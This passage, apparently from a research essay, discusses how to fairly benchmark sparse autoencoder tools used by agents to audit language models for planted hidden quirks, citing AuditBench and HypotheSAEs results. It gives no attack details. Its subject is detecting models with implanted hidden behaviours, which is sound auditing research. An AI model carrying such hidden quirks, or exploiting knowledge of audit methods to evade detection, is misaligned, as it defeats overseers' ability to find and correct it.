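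Every method should have the same budget. AuditBench limits the agent's tokens and guesses, but a full budget would also count training an SAE and describing its latents, which prompting doesn't require. The baseline without an SAE should get as much development as the SAE tool. In AuditBench, giving the agent prefilling did not help until the researchers also automated the writing of prompts.

The benchmark must also check whether findings are true. An AuditBench agent can succeed with nine false accusations and one correct one, which would be a poor result in a real audit. A stricter score would penalise false findings, but it would also need a way to handle true findings that nobody planted, since Llama has quirks of its own. The held-out tests by Movva and colleagues and by Kempf and colleagues check each finding, but on real data they can't be used to measure how many true findings a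 method missed. Movva and colleagues partly addressed this by using texts whose outcome depended on five known topics. HypotheSAEs matched the topics with an average F1 of 0.58 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for the other two methods.

To test whether one SAE is more useful than another, researchers would have to keep the agent, prompts and budget fixed and change only the SAE. The auditing studies compared SAEs only with other tools, so they can't show whether a better SAEBench score leads to more discoveries. The experiment should also include a control SAE to measure how much an agent gains from any list of suggestive phrases. It would need many runs. Even with 896 attempts per tool, as in AuditBench, two SAEs with success rates near 36 percent would have to differ by about 4 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant, and that is if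 the attempts were independent.
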